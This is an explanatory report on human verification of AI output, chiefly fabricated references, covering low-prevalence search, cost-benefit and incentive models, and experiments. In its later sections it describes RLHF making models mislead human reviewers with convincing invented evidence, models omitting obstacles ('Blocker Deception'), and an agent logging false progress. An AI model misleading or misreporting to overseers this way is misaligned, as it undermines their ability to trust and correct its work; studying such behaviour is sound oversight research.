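Most attempts to stop people missing rare targets have failed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, mention experiments in which it did not help to make people wait before answering or to use an eye tracker to show them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) reported that many misses were hasty responses, which people caught if they could change their answer. But Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict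 low prevalence visual search performance*, note that other researchers could not replicate this.

People who take their time seem to miss less. Peltier and Becker tested 141 students and found a correlation of 0.79 between how accurately they searched for rare targets and how long they spent on displays without one. Memory, attention, introversion and skill at finding common targets also helped predict who would do well. The link with time is only a correlation, but it suggests that reviewers who spend fewer seconds on each reference may miss more errors.

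A more promising method is to add targets on purpose. Becker and colleagues had people search for rare targets and mixed in extra displays, called probe trials, that always contained one. In their last experiment, this raised the share of targets that people found in the ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%, with no increase in false alarms. Adding 50 probes to 150 ordinary displays gave people a third more to search, and they missed about 18% fewer targets. For a reference list, that would be a lot of extra work for the improvement.

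Probes also help only with the kind of target they contain. When people searched for both a T and an O, but the probes contained only one of those letters, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that probes drew people's gaze towards shapes resembling the more common probe target. A reviewer who practises on wholly invented papers may therefore get no better at spotting a real paper with the wrong authors.

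Adding targets can backfire when they are hard to recognise. Chen and Howe used students and artificial images to compare two ways of organising breast screening. In one, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image, along with many extra images that all contained a target, so the workload was the same. With the more realistic images, the extra targets increased detection but nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20%, and readers got no better at telling images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe advise against trying the method in clinics.

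Methods that merely lower the threshold for flagging a problem are more attractive for checking references than for cancer screening, because a false alarm about a reference usually means one more lookup rather than further tests for a worried patient.

Planted errors can also measure the share of errors that reviewers miss, which is otherwise hard to know. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely use planted cases to assess radiologists. An editor could do the same with false references, if someone removed them before publication. The measurement would be rough unless the editor planted many. If reviewers caught 14 of 20, their true catch rate could be from about 46% to 88%.

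Offering larger rewards for finding rare targets helps modestly. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* by Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), people searched for three possible targets, which made up 70%, 20% and 10% of appearances. In one experiment the rarest target earned seven points and the most common earned one, while in another every target earned two. The larger reward for the rare target narrowed the gap in speed and accuracy, but people still found the common target faster and missed it less often. Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe this comparison, between separate groups of 36 volunteers, as exploratory.

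Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because people who know that targets are rare tend to miss the same ones. If two people each missed 30% of errors independently, both would miss the same error only 9% of the time. Studies disagree on whether having two people search reduces the low-prevalence effect, and majority voting can make it worse. If each person independently recognises a target with probability p, a majority of three recognises it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. In the experiment with 10% cancerous cells, the average student missed just over half of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed more.

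Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and people received feedback on these. The rest were unlabelled, and a fifth of them showed cancerous cells. When a fifth of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. When half of the feedback images did, individuals missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

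The best results came from asking people how likely each cell was to be cancerous and then correcting their estimates with the formula

**ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β**

Here p is the original estimate and f is the corrected one. The images with known answers determine α, which stretches or compresses the estimates, and β, which moves them all up or down. Correcting each person's estimates made the results worse at first, with about 60% of cancerous cells missed. The researchers then averaged the estimates of nine people and corrected the averages too. The final labels missed about 9% of cancerous cells, with about 3% false alarms, while a simple vote of nine people missed 28%.

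This method takes nine judgements per item and a supply of items with known answers. One lookup is a quicker and more reliable way to check that a reference exists, but the method might be worth the effort for a few important claims whose support is open to dispute. A single reviewer could still use part of the method by noting how doubtful each reference seems, instead of just passing or rejecting it.

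Changing the question reviewers are asked may suit reference lists better. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that looked most like a target, instead of saying whether one was present, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. This would be impractical at an airport, because every bag would then contain a suspect item. The effect also returned when other researchers asked people to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target. With references, an editor can settle that question by looking up the entry. An editor could ask reviewers for the five most doubtful entries in a list, however sound the list seems, and look them up in about five minutes.

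## Why people check less when the AI is usually right

Checking fewer references can be sensible when nearly all of them are real. A check takes about the same time whether or not the reference is wrong, but it prevents damage only if there is an error.

### When a check pays

Suppose that a check costs c, including the checker's time, and that a share e of the references are wrong. The checker catches a wrong one with probability h, the catch rate, which is one minus the miss rate. Each error that gets through does damage D. On average a check prevents e × h × D of damage, so it pays if

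**e × h × D > c**

If a check costs $1 and catches 90% of errors, and each uncaught error causes $200 of damage, then each check prevents an average of $9 of damage at a 5% error rate, $1.80 at 1%, and 90 cents at 0.5%. Checking costs more than it saves when the error rate is below 1 / (0.9 × 200), or about 0.56%.

The break-even rate depends heavily on what is at stake and on the kind of check. The table uses a 90% catch rate throughout. The $7.50 is the cost per claim of the professional annotators in the study by Niwa and colleagues, and the $5,000 is the fine in *Mata v. Avianca*.

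| Kind of check | Cost of a check | Damage from an undetected error | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence check | $1 | $5 | 22% |
| Existence check | $1 | $200 | 0.56% |
| Existence check | $1 | $5,000 | 0.02% |
| Support check | $7.50 | $200 | 4.2% |
| Support check | $7.50 | $5,000 | 0.17% |

At the 0.27% error rate that Yin and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central, checking that a source exists is worthwhile if an error would do $5,000 of damage, but not if it would do $200. People are much further from being able to stop checking whether sources support the claims. Even on a strict test, the 23 to 61% of claims that Onweller and colleagues found unsupported is far above the 4.2% below which people could sensibly stop.

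Checking is also worth less when checkers catch fewer errors. If the low-prevalence effect led them to miss half of the errors, a $1 check against $200 of damage would stop being worth its cost when the error rate fell below 1%, instead of 0.56%.

Someone who stops checking after switching to a better model may save time but gain no accuracy. If a model gets 5% of references wrong and a check catches 90% of those errors, 0.5% of the references are still wrong. A better model that gets 0.5% wrong leaves just as many errors if nobody checks its references.

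A checker has to know the error rate to apply the rule. Someone who relies on personal experience would need about 540 lookups in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.56%. At a minute each, that takes nine hours. People who stop checking also won't find out if the rate changes, for instance when they move to a more obscure subject.

A user who overestimates an improved model can end up worse off than with the older one. Suppose the error rate falls from 5% to 2%, but the user believes it is close to zero and stops checking. With the older model, the user checked everything and lost $2 per reference, $1 for the check and $1 in damage from missed errors. With the newer model, unchecked errors cause $4 of damage per reference. If the user had kept checking, the total would have been $1.40.

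Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, derive a more general version of this result. In their mathematical model, people divide a limited amount of effort among projects they do with an AI. If they judge the AI's ability correctly, a better AI raises total output, and they don't work less overall because they put the effort they save into more projects. If they overestimate the AI, they cut their effort per project too far, and over some range a better AI lowers total output. If they underestimate it, output still rises as the AI improves, but more slowly.

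### When someone else bears the damage

A checker who bears all the damage from missed errors loses nothing by stopping at the break-even error rate. If other people bear most of the damage, the checker stops too early. Say an undetected fabrication does $200 of damage, of which only $20 falls on the person who could have caught it. That person has no reason to do a $1 check once the error rate is below 5.6%, although the check remains worthwhile overall down to 0.56%. At an error rate of 2%, the check prevents $3.60 of damage on average but saves the checker only 36 cents. Peer reviewers are an extreme case, since a fabricated reference in somebody else's paper does them almost no harm.

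In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model workers who decide how much to verify based on their own costs, while their institution judges them by results. They find that tiny differences in how well people verify can lead to very different behaviour. The same is true under the break-even rule. At an error rate of 0.55% and $200 of damage per error, checking everything is slightly better than checking nothing for a worker who catches 92% of errors, but slightly worse for one who catches 90%.

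Liability rules can make the person who is able to check pay for the damage. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, compare these rules in a model of an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who relies on an AI system. If the expert is liable for harm to others, the expert has the right incentive to check, but the developer has little reason to invest in accuracy. Making the developer liable encourages investment in accuracy but weakens the expert's incentive to check. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should be liable only where checking is critical, and that the developer should be liable once the technology is accurate enough. They also find that improving the technology can backfire, because experts may stop checking while their checks are still worth having.

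### An experiment with recruiters

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) is the most direct experimental test of whether better AI reduces human effort. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

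Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI, a "bad" AI that was right about 75% of the time, a "good" one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one. The instructions stated how accurate each recruiter's AI was. Recruiters reviewed four applications without AI and eight with it, and learned after each whether they had been right. The main results come from the other 32 applications, which they reviewed without feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. For each AI group, the figures below are the average for the group without AI plus the estimated effect of that group's AI.

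| AI | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 8.1 | 72.3% |
| Bad (75% accurate) | 53% | 30 | 8.7 | 75.4% |
| Good (85% accurate) | 74% | 19 | 8.2 | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 85% | 19 | 8.1 | 84.8% |

Recruiters with the bad AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the good AI, a difference too large to put down to chance. The two groups also differed slightly in how much of each application they opened, measured by clicks, and by one point in correct decisions (p = 0.52), but chance could easily explain both differences. The finding that the better AI led to worse assessments depends on a second measure, a score from 1 to 10 that also reflects how confident recruiters were in each decision. The bad-AI group scored about 0.2 points higher, which is borderline statistically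 significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

The comparison with recruiters who had no AI is more relevant to how much checking people have to do. Recruiters with the good AI took about as long as those without AI, and so did recruiters with the perfect AI, even though they were told it was more than 99% accurate. In this experiment, inaccurate AI made people work more than they would have on their own, and accurate AI did not reduce their work.

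The recruiters also added little or nothing to the AI's accuracy. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the group with the good AI would have got 85% of decisions right by accepting every recommendation, but got only 74% right. The published percentages imply that this group rejected about half of the wrong recommendations and about a fifth of the right ones, and there were far more right ones. These estimates are rough. The same calculation for the bad AI implies that recruiters rejected about 95% of its wrong recommendations, which is hard to believe of people who were right 72% of the time unaided.

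Collins also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. For example, they described the good AI as having made "a few" mistakes and the bad one "some", so it's unclear what recruiters were reacting to. He doubts that the difference in accuracy between the two groups would replicate, but thinks the difference in time is more likely to.

### How better AI could lead to worse decisions

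Dell'Acqua designed the experiment to test a mathematical model. In the model, a recruiter uses an AI's signal about a candidate to work out how likely the candidate is to be good. The recruiter can then decide on that basis without further effort, or put in effort C to find out the truth. If a correct decision is worth 1, the effort is worthwhile only when the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C.

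The recruiter investigates every candidate if the AI is useless, since all of them are doubtful, and nobody if the AI is perfect, and makes no mistakes in either case. Between these extremes, the recruiter trusts some signals that turn out to be wrong, so joint accuracy falls and then rises as the AI becomes more accurate. The table shows the model's results for an effort cost of 0.2, with half of the candidates good.

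| Accuracy of the AI alone | Decisions made without effort | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 75% | 40% | 96.0% |
| 88% | 74% | 96.3% |
| 94% | 88% | 97.8% |
| 98% | 97% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The U shape depends on the assumption that effort always reveals the right answer, so a person with a useless AI never makes a mistake. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that a more realistic model would give a J shape, in which joint accuracy dips and then climbs above its starting point. If effort in this example produced the right answer 90% of the time, joint accuracy would start at 90%, fall to 87% with an AI that was right 75% of the time, and reach 92% with one that was right 88% of the time. Better AI could still reduce joint accuracy, but only over a limited range of AI accuracy.

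The recruiters with the perfect AI lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy by overruling it. The same assumption implies that this can't happen, because any extra effort would uncover the truth.

The assumption fits looking up a reference better than judging mathematical ability from a job application, because a lookup usually settles whether the work exists. A dip in joint accuracy is therefore more plausible when people check whether references exist than the recruiters' results suggest.

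### The cost of paying people to check

Many people who check AI output work for someone else, who has to give them a reason to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school argue that providing this incentive becomes more expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* (2026), they expect some employers to respond by delaying the adoption of advanced AI, relying on it entirely and accepting occasional failures, or even preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

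A simple example shows the core of the argument. An employer pays a bonus b for each reference that is right in the final text, but can't see whether the worker checked it. A worker who doesn't check receives the bonus with probability 1 − e. A worker who does check receives it with probability 1 − e + eh, but bears the cost c. Checking therefore raises expected pay by b × e × h, and the worker will do it only if

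**b ≥ c / (e × h)**

If a check costs the worker $1 and catches 90% of errors, the bonus has to be about $11 at a 10% error rate, $111 at 1% and $1,111 at 0.1%. The employer owes the bonus for almost every reference, because almost every reference is right. At a 1% error rate, the employer would be paying about $111 per reference for a check that, in the earlier example, prevents $1.80 of damage.

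Colliard and Zhao (2025) describe a similar effect in finance in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*. Better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so employers must pay workers more to stop them shirking.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalise Bastani and Cachon's result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. They prove that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/e, where e is the error rate. Checking only a random sample of the work doesn't remove the problem. They also find that more complicated pay rules can slow this growth, but that the pay needed still rises without limit as e approaches zero, as long as pay depends only on whether the outputs are correct.

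An employer could pay a bonus only if the whole list is correct. A list of 100 references with a 1% error rate has no errors 37% of the time without checking and 90% of the time with it. A bonus of about $186 is then enough to make checking worthwhile, and it costs the employer an average of $1.68 per reference, far less than $111. But if the error rate falls to 0.1%, most lists have no errors even without checking, so the average cost rises to about $12 per reference.

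### Other ways to reward checking

Paying only for errors that workers catch avoids most of the expense. The reward per error must still be $111 at a 1% error rate, but the employer pays it for only about nine references in 1,000, or $1 per reference on average. The proof by Yin, Su and Li doesn't rule out this scheme, because the reward depends on what the AI originally wrote as well as on whether the final text is right.

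Paying workers for each error they find has several drawbacks. A worker who carefully checks 100 references will find no errors about 40% of the time and earn nothing, and the employer can't tell this worker from one who never looked. Workers also have an incentive to report doubtful entries as errors, so someone has to check the reports. Anyone who both runs the AI and checks its output could add errors and collect the reward for finding them. The employer also has to raise the reward as models improve. If the error rate falls to 0.5% and the reward stays at $111, checking a reference earns only 50 cents on average, and a worker who values the effort at $1 will stop.

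Fining people for the errors they miss can also motivate them to check cheaply. At a 1% error rate the fine must be $111, the same as the bonus, but a worker who checks everything would pay it for only one reference in 1,000. Yin, Su and Li exclude fines by assuming that payments can't be negative. Courts use fines, but fines work only if someone discovers the error. If one error in ten is discovered, the fine must be ten times as large. Researchers face a much weaker threat, since publishers had acted on very few of the papers flagged in the Lancet audit.

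Yin, Su and Li propose planting errors and paying workers for catching them. This is a different use of planted errors from measuring how many a reviewer misses. Suppose an employer puts a known error into 5% of references. Checking pays if 0.05 × 0.9 × b is at least $1, where b is the reward, so a reward of about $22 is enough, at an average cost of $1 per reference. The calculation doesn't include the AI's own error rate, so the employer doesn't have to raise the reward as the AI improves.

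The employer can plant errors by altering the AI's output or by reusing past mistakes that people have corrected. Workers must not be able to recognise these errors without checking, or they will look for them and ignore the rest. Altered output is easier to produce, but old mistakes look more like the errors workers are supposed to find.

Yin, Su and Li tested their scheme on data from a US election survey and on protein data. The aim was to estimate a quantity from a limited number of human judgements. For the same precision, the scheme cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey data and about 70% less on the protein data. These savings partly reflect their method of choosing which items people should judge. The workers were also simulated, with a formula determining how much effort they made for a given reward, so the tests don't show whether real people would respond the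 same way.

An employer may also be able to observe effort directly, which would remove the need for a bonus. For example, workers could link to the database record for every reference or quote the passage that supports each claim. Quicker checks also help, because the bonus is proportional to the effort a check takes. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon argues that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results.

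However, no payment scheme changes the break-even rule. In the example with $200 at stake, a $1 check prevents an average of 18 cents of damage at a 0.1% error rate. Even an employer who paid only what the check costs the worker would be better off without it.

### Do people check less in practice?

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a more recent online experiment in which participants judged factual claims with the help of AI predictions. Participants did put in less effort when the AI was confident, which is sensible if its confident predictions are more often correct. But they also gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information.

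People can therefore check less and still trust the AI too little. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the best policy is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident. For a reference list, this would mean accepting some entries without a human check, provided the model's confidence reliably predicted whether they were real.

Professionals can also fail to benefit from an accurate AI. Moehring and other researchers studied hundreds of radiologists, and Wharton summarises the findings. Those with an AI diagnostic tool performed about as well on average as those without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three quarters of the radiologists. They gave its predictions some weight, but too little compared with their own judgement. They also treated its predictions as independent evidence, when these were often based on information the radiologists had already seen.

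These studies show how people respond to AI predictions, but not how much they check a chatbot's references as its error rate falls. In the fact-checking experiment, people's effort varied with the AI's confidence in each claim, but a better model may look just as confident as its predecessor. A direct test would give people reference lists with error rates of, say, 10%, 1% and 0.1%, and record how many entries they looked up. Researchers do not appear to have published such a test in 2025 or 2026. Surveys such as the one in *GhostCite* cover only one point in time, so they can't show whether researchers who don't check now checked more when models made more mistakes.

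## Whether the errors that remain are harder to recognise

A careful reviewer who checks every output may still catch a smaller share of a newer model's errors, because those errors may look more like correct output. To test this, researchers would have to mix wrong outputs from an older and a newer model together, hide which model wrote each one, and compare how often reviewers miss each model's errors. Otherwise, any difference could arise because the newer model makes fewer errors or because reviewers check its output less carefully.

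Rowe (2026) argues in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less* that telling students to check everything a chatbot writes now has the opposite of its intended effect. Universities give this advice partly in the hope that students will find mistakes and learn to be sceptical, which worked while errors were frequent and crude. In Rowe's account, the errors that better models still make are rare and fluently worded, and they occur in the subjects where independent checking was always hardest. Students therefore check, find nothing, and trust the tool more, even when they have missed an error.

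Rowe's essay contains no data, and part of its argument is true by definition. The errors that remain after checking are always the ones checkers missed, however good the model is. Evidence could support or refute only the other part, which is about the errors in a model's output before anyone checks it.

### A lower catch rate without subtler errors

The share of errors that reviewers catch can fall even if no individual error becomes harder to spot. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of crude errors and 50% of subtle ones, whichever model made them.

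| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Crude errors, % of outputs | 10 | 0.5 |
| Subtle errors, % of outputs | 2 | 1.5 |
| Share of errors caught | 87.5% | 61% |
| Undetected errors, % of outputs | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The newer model makes fewer errors of both kinds. Reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors only because three quarters of them are subtle, compared with a sixth of the older model's. Reviewers would be right that the errors have become harder to catch, but only about half as many get past them. The newer model would leave as many undetected errors as the older one only if it made about twice as many subtle errors, or if reviewers caught fewer than 2% of the subtle errors it makes now.

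Reviewers who don't realise that their catch rate has fallen may underestimate how many errors they are missing. With the newer model, they find about 12 errors in 1,000 outputs. If they assume they still catch 87.5% of errors, they will conclude that they missed about two, when they actually missed about eight.

Reviewers could catch more of the newer model's errors by reading its output twice. If the second reading caught the same shares of what the first missed, they would catch 81% of errors, still a smaller share than with the older model. The review would take twice as long, so reviewers can have more checking to do even though there are fewer errors to find.

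The errors in references have shifted in a similar way, from invented works towards claims that the cited work does not support. A title search exposes the first kind of error but not the second.

### Training that rewards approval

Training could also make individual errors more convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, people rate a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. This rewards answers that look right to people, whether or not they are right.

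In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on small models with 7 billion parameters. In one task, a model answered questions about long texts and argued for its answers, and 35 paid readers had three minutes to judge each one. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. The researchers calculated the miss rate only from problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the difficulty of the problems can't explain the change.

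| Task | What the training rewarded | Miss rate before RLHF | Miss rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted judgements of answers to such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved. The reviewers also tried as hard as before. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. Before the training, a model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence, such as statistics, was more believable. One program written after RLHF passed every test the reviewers tried but only 27% of the benchmark's own tests. The program written before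 RLHF passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the experiment probably inflated these effects. In the full article on ICLR Blogposts, they point out that the model scoring the answers never saw the texts, so it could reward little except how persuasive an answer sounded. The software also cut the texts so short that in about 86 to 88% of cases the answering model could not have worked out the right answer. Wen and colleagues replied that they set these limits deliberately, because real reviewers often lack time to read a long source, but their paper did not mention the limits.

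Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three settings, with the full texts, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the model's scores rose. When they used the newer model with text missing again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the scores rose, so the missing text alone can't account for the original result. They did not repeat the experiments with human reviewers, so nobody knows how much the miss rates would have risen in a better set-up.

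Both studies suggest that this kind of training is most likely to produce convincing errors when the scorer can't tell right from wrong. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness, and these misled reviewers far less often. Developers can do the same for fabricated references, because software can look up whether a work exists. It is harder to do when checking whether a source supports a claim, because a rater with three minutes and a 40-page source has to judge mostly by how plausible the claim sounds.

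### Errors of omission

A model can also mislead people by leaving something out. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the name "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

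An omission is hard to catch because the text contains no wrong item to look up. Suppose someone asks an agent to compare ten papers, and it can't open one of them. If it writes about the other nine without mentioning the problem, a reviewer can read every cited source without finding an error. The tenth paper is not among the N items in the formula for the burden. To notice that it is missing, the reviewer has to compare the agent's report with the original request or read a log of the agent's steps.

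OpenAI's tests measured how often the models left out an obstacle, not how often people noticed the omission. They are evidence that one hard-to-see kind of error became more common between two versions, while most other measures stayed the same or improved.

### How real a fabricated reference looks

A convincing appearance matters less for references, because the result of a lookup doesn't depend on how plausible the reference seems. It can still mislead someone who checks too quickly. In the reviews that GPT-4o wrote for Linardon and colleagues, 33 of the fabricated references had a DOI. Twelve of these DOIs did not work, and the other 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects. A checker who only confirmed that the link opened an article would have accepted those 21, while one who also read the article's title could have caught all 33.

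A wrong DOI doesn't prove that a work is fabricated. About 60% of the wrong DOIs that GPT-4o gave (51 of them) were for real works. The checker also has to search for the title to find out whether the work exists.

Samar Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* examines 100 hallucinated citations from 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Ansari classified 66 of the citations as total fabrications and 27 as partly corrupted, with the rest in smaller categories such as placeholders. All 100 had more than one kind of fault. Ansari argues that these combinations get citations past several of the reviewers' rules of thumb at once, which would explain why peer review missed them.

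It is at least as likely that the reviewers never looked the citations up. A search for the title would probably have exposed the 66 total fabrications, however convincing their other details were. The sample also includes only citations that got past reviewers, so it can't show whether these looked more convincing than the ones reviewers caught or the ones older models produced.

### What a classifier can detect from the text

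Fabricated references still differ from real ones in ways that software can detect without looking anything up. Naser trained a classifier on 27 features of a reference's text, such as the number of authors and the length of the journal's name. Such classifiers are usually measured by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the classifier will rate a randomly chosen fabricated reference as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1.

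Naser's best classifier had an AUC of 0.88. When Naser tested it on references from a model left out of the training data, the average AUC was 0.83. If suspicion follows the normal distributions described earlier, these figures correspond to sensitivities of about 1.6 and 1.4, somewhat below the 2 in the example of a reviewer skimming a list.

People may not be able to see the differences the classifier uses. The most useful single feature, how recent the work was, had an AUC of only 0.62. Fabricated references named slightly fewer authors on average (1.8 compared with 2.1) and included "et al." less often (5% compared with 22%). The classifier does well by combining many such weak clues, which a person reading down a list is unlikely to do. But a specialist may know that a supposed author has never worked on the subject, which the classifier can't detect.

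About 58% of the references that Naser labelled as hallucinated had narrowly missed the cutoff for a match and were probably real, so the classifier also learned partly to recognise real papers with garbled details. Its AUC for separating real works from invented ones could be higher or lower than 0.88.

Even a classifier with a good AUC can raise many false alarms when fabrications are rare. Under the same assumption about normal distributions, a classifier with an AUC of 0.88 that catches nine out of ten fabrications will also flag about 36% of real references. In a list of 1,000 references with ten fabrications, it would flag nine fabrications and about 360 real references.

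### Errors that people miss while checking

Some errors get past people who are looking for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check a computer-use agent, a system that operates a web browser for its user and logs its steps. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

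The researchers first watched people use the agent for three tasks. Of the 31 attempts that people finished, 16 had a wrong result. In one of them, the agent added two items to a shopping cart but logged three, and the user believed the log. When the researchers later tested several ways of summarising the log, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, so a sensible plan can make it harder to notice a mistake in carrying it out.

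For the last study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements, showed whether the agent had met each one, and linked each requirement to the relevant screenshots. Each person judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
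| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply the counts in the second row. People accepted the same number of wrong answers with either display, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from their accepting two right answers that they had rejected with the old one. They were also faster with the new display and more confident about the errors they missed, but with only 12 people, the time saving could be due to chance and the increase in confidence is only just statistically significant.

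The design of the display may have contributed to this confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based its contents on the agent's own reasoning, so if the log contained a false claim that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark beside that requirement.

People missed 46% of the errors in both conditions. The errors were not rare enough to explain this, since half of the answers were wrong. People also spent about four minutes on each answer, so they were not just accepting answers without checking them. The agent ran on GPT-5, so errors from a fairly recent model can be hard to recognise. But the researchers favoured tasks that nobody could verify from a single screenshot, and they did not test an older model for comparison.

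### Comparisons across model generations

None of these experiments with people compared errors from successive generations of models. Wen and colleagues came closest, but they compared the same model before and after one stage of training.

Naser's classifiers give an indirect comparison. For each of the ten models in the study, Naser trained a classifier on references from the other nine and tested it on that model's references. A lower AUC means that the fabrications were harder to tell from real references.

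| Developer | Older model | AUC | Newer model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | GPT-5-mini | 0.89 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.89 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.74 |

The newer model's fabrications were harder to recognise in both cases, which gives the claim some support. But the AUC fell only slightly for OpenAI, whose newer model fabricated much less than its predecessor, and a lot for Anthropic, whose newer model fabricated more. If errors became harder to recognise because models improved, OpenAI should have had the larger drop. The works that Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 cited also overlapped least with those cited by the other models in the study, so a classifier trained on those models may have been a poor fit for it.

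The type of fabrication also changed in OpenAI's models. Naser found that 37% of GPT-5-mini's hallucinated references only loosely resembled any real paper, compared with 1 to 3% for GPT-4o-mini and nearly all the models from other developers. Those models mostly produced slightly distorted versions of real references. A loose invention is easier to detect with a database lookup, because the search returns no similar title that the checker might mistake for the cited work. Someone judging by eye may find it harder to detect, because it doesn't contain a familiar title with a visible mistake.

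## Checking less than everything: automatic lookup, triage and sampling

Looking up every reference by hand takes about the same time no matter how few are fabricated. Software can do the same lookups at almost no cost, so people only have to check the references it can't confirm. For claims that can't be checked against a database, people can use the model's stated confidence to choose what to check, or check a random sample and skip the rest if the sample has few enough errors.

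### Testing links before the model answers

Rao and colleagues found that 5 to 18% of the links from ten systems failed. They also built urlhealth, a tool that a model can use to test its links before it answers. The tool requests each address and labels the link live if the page loads. If the server reports that the page doesn't exist, urlhealth runs the Wayback Machine test described earlier to tell stale links from probably hallucinated ones. It labels the link unknown if it gets any other result, such as a timeout or a block on automated requests.

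Three models answered 435 expert questions with access to urlhealth, which let them test their links, replace the bad ones and test again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went through about four rounds per question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fewer than two.

| Model | Broken links without urlhealth | Broken links with urlhealth | Links urlhealth could not classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
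| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The share of broken links fell 6- to 79-fold, to under 1% for every model. But urlhealth could not classify 10 to 20% of the links the models proposed, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and blocks. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of the unclassified links in a real browser and found that 11% were dead. So about 1 to 2% of all proposed links were dead but undetected. If the final answers contained a similar share, they had more undetected dead links than detected ones.

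Someone testing the unclassified links by hand would have about one to check per question from Gemini, two from GPT-5.1 and nearly four from Claude. That is far fewer than the 10 to 18 links the models proposed per question. However, this reduces only the work of checking whether links work, because Rao and colleagues did not test whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

The tool also helps only if the model acts on its results. In a preliminary test with a much smaller model, gpt-5-nano, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were still broken. The model ran urlhealth but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, and 48 probably hallucinated links remained through as many as 14 rounds. A program that deleted flagged links itself would avoid this problem but leave some claims without a source.

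### How false alarms limit the saving

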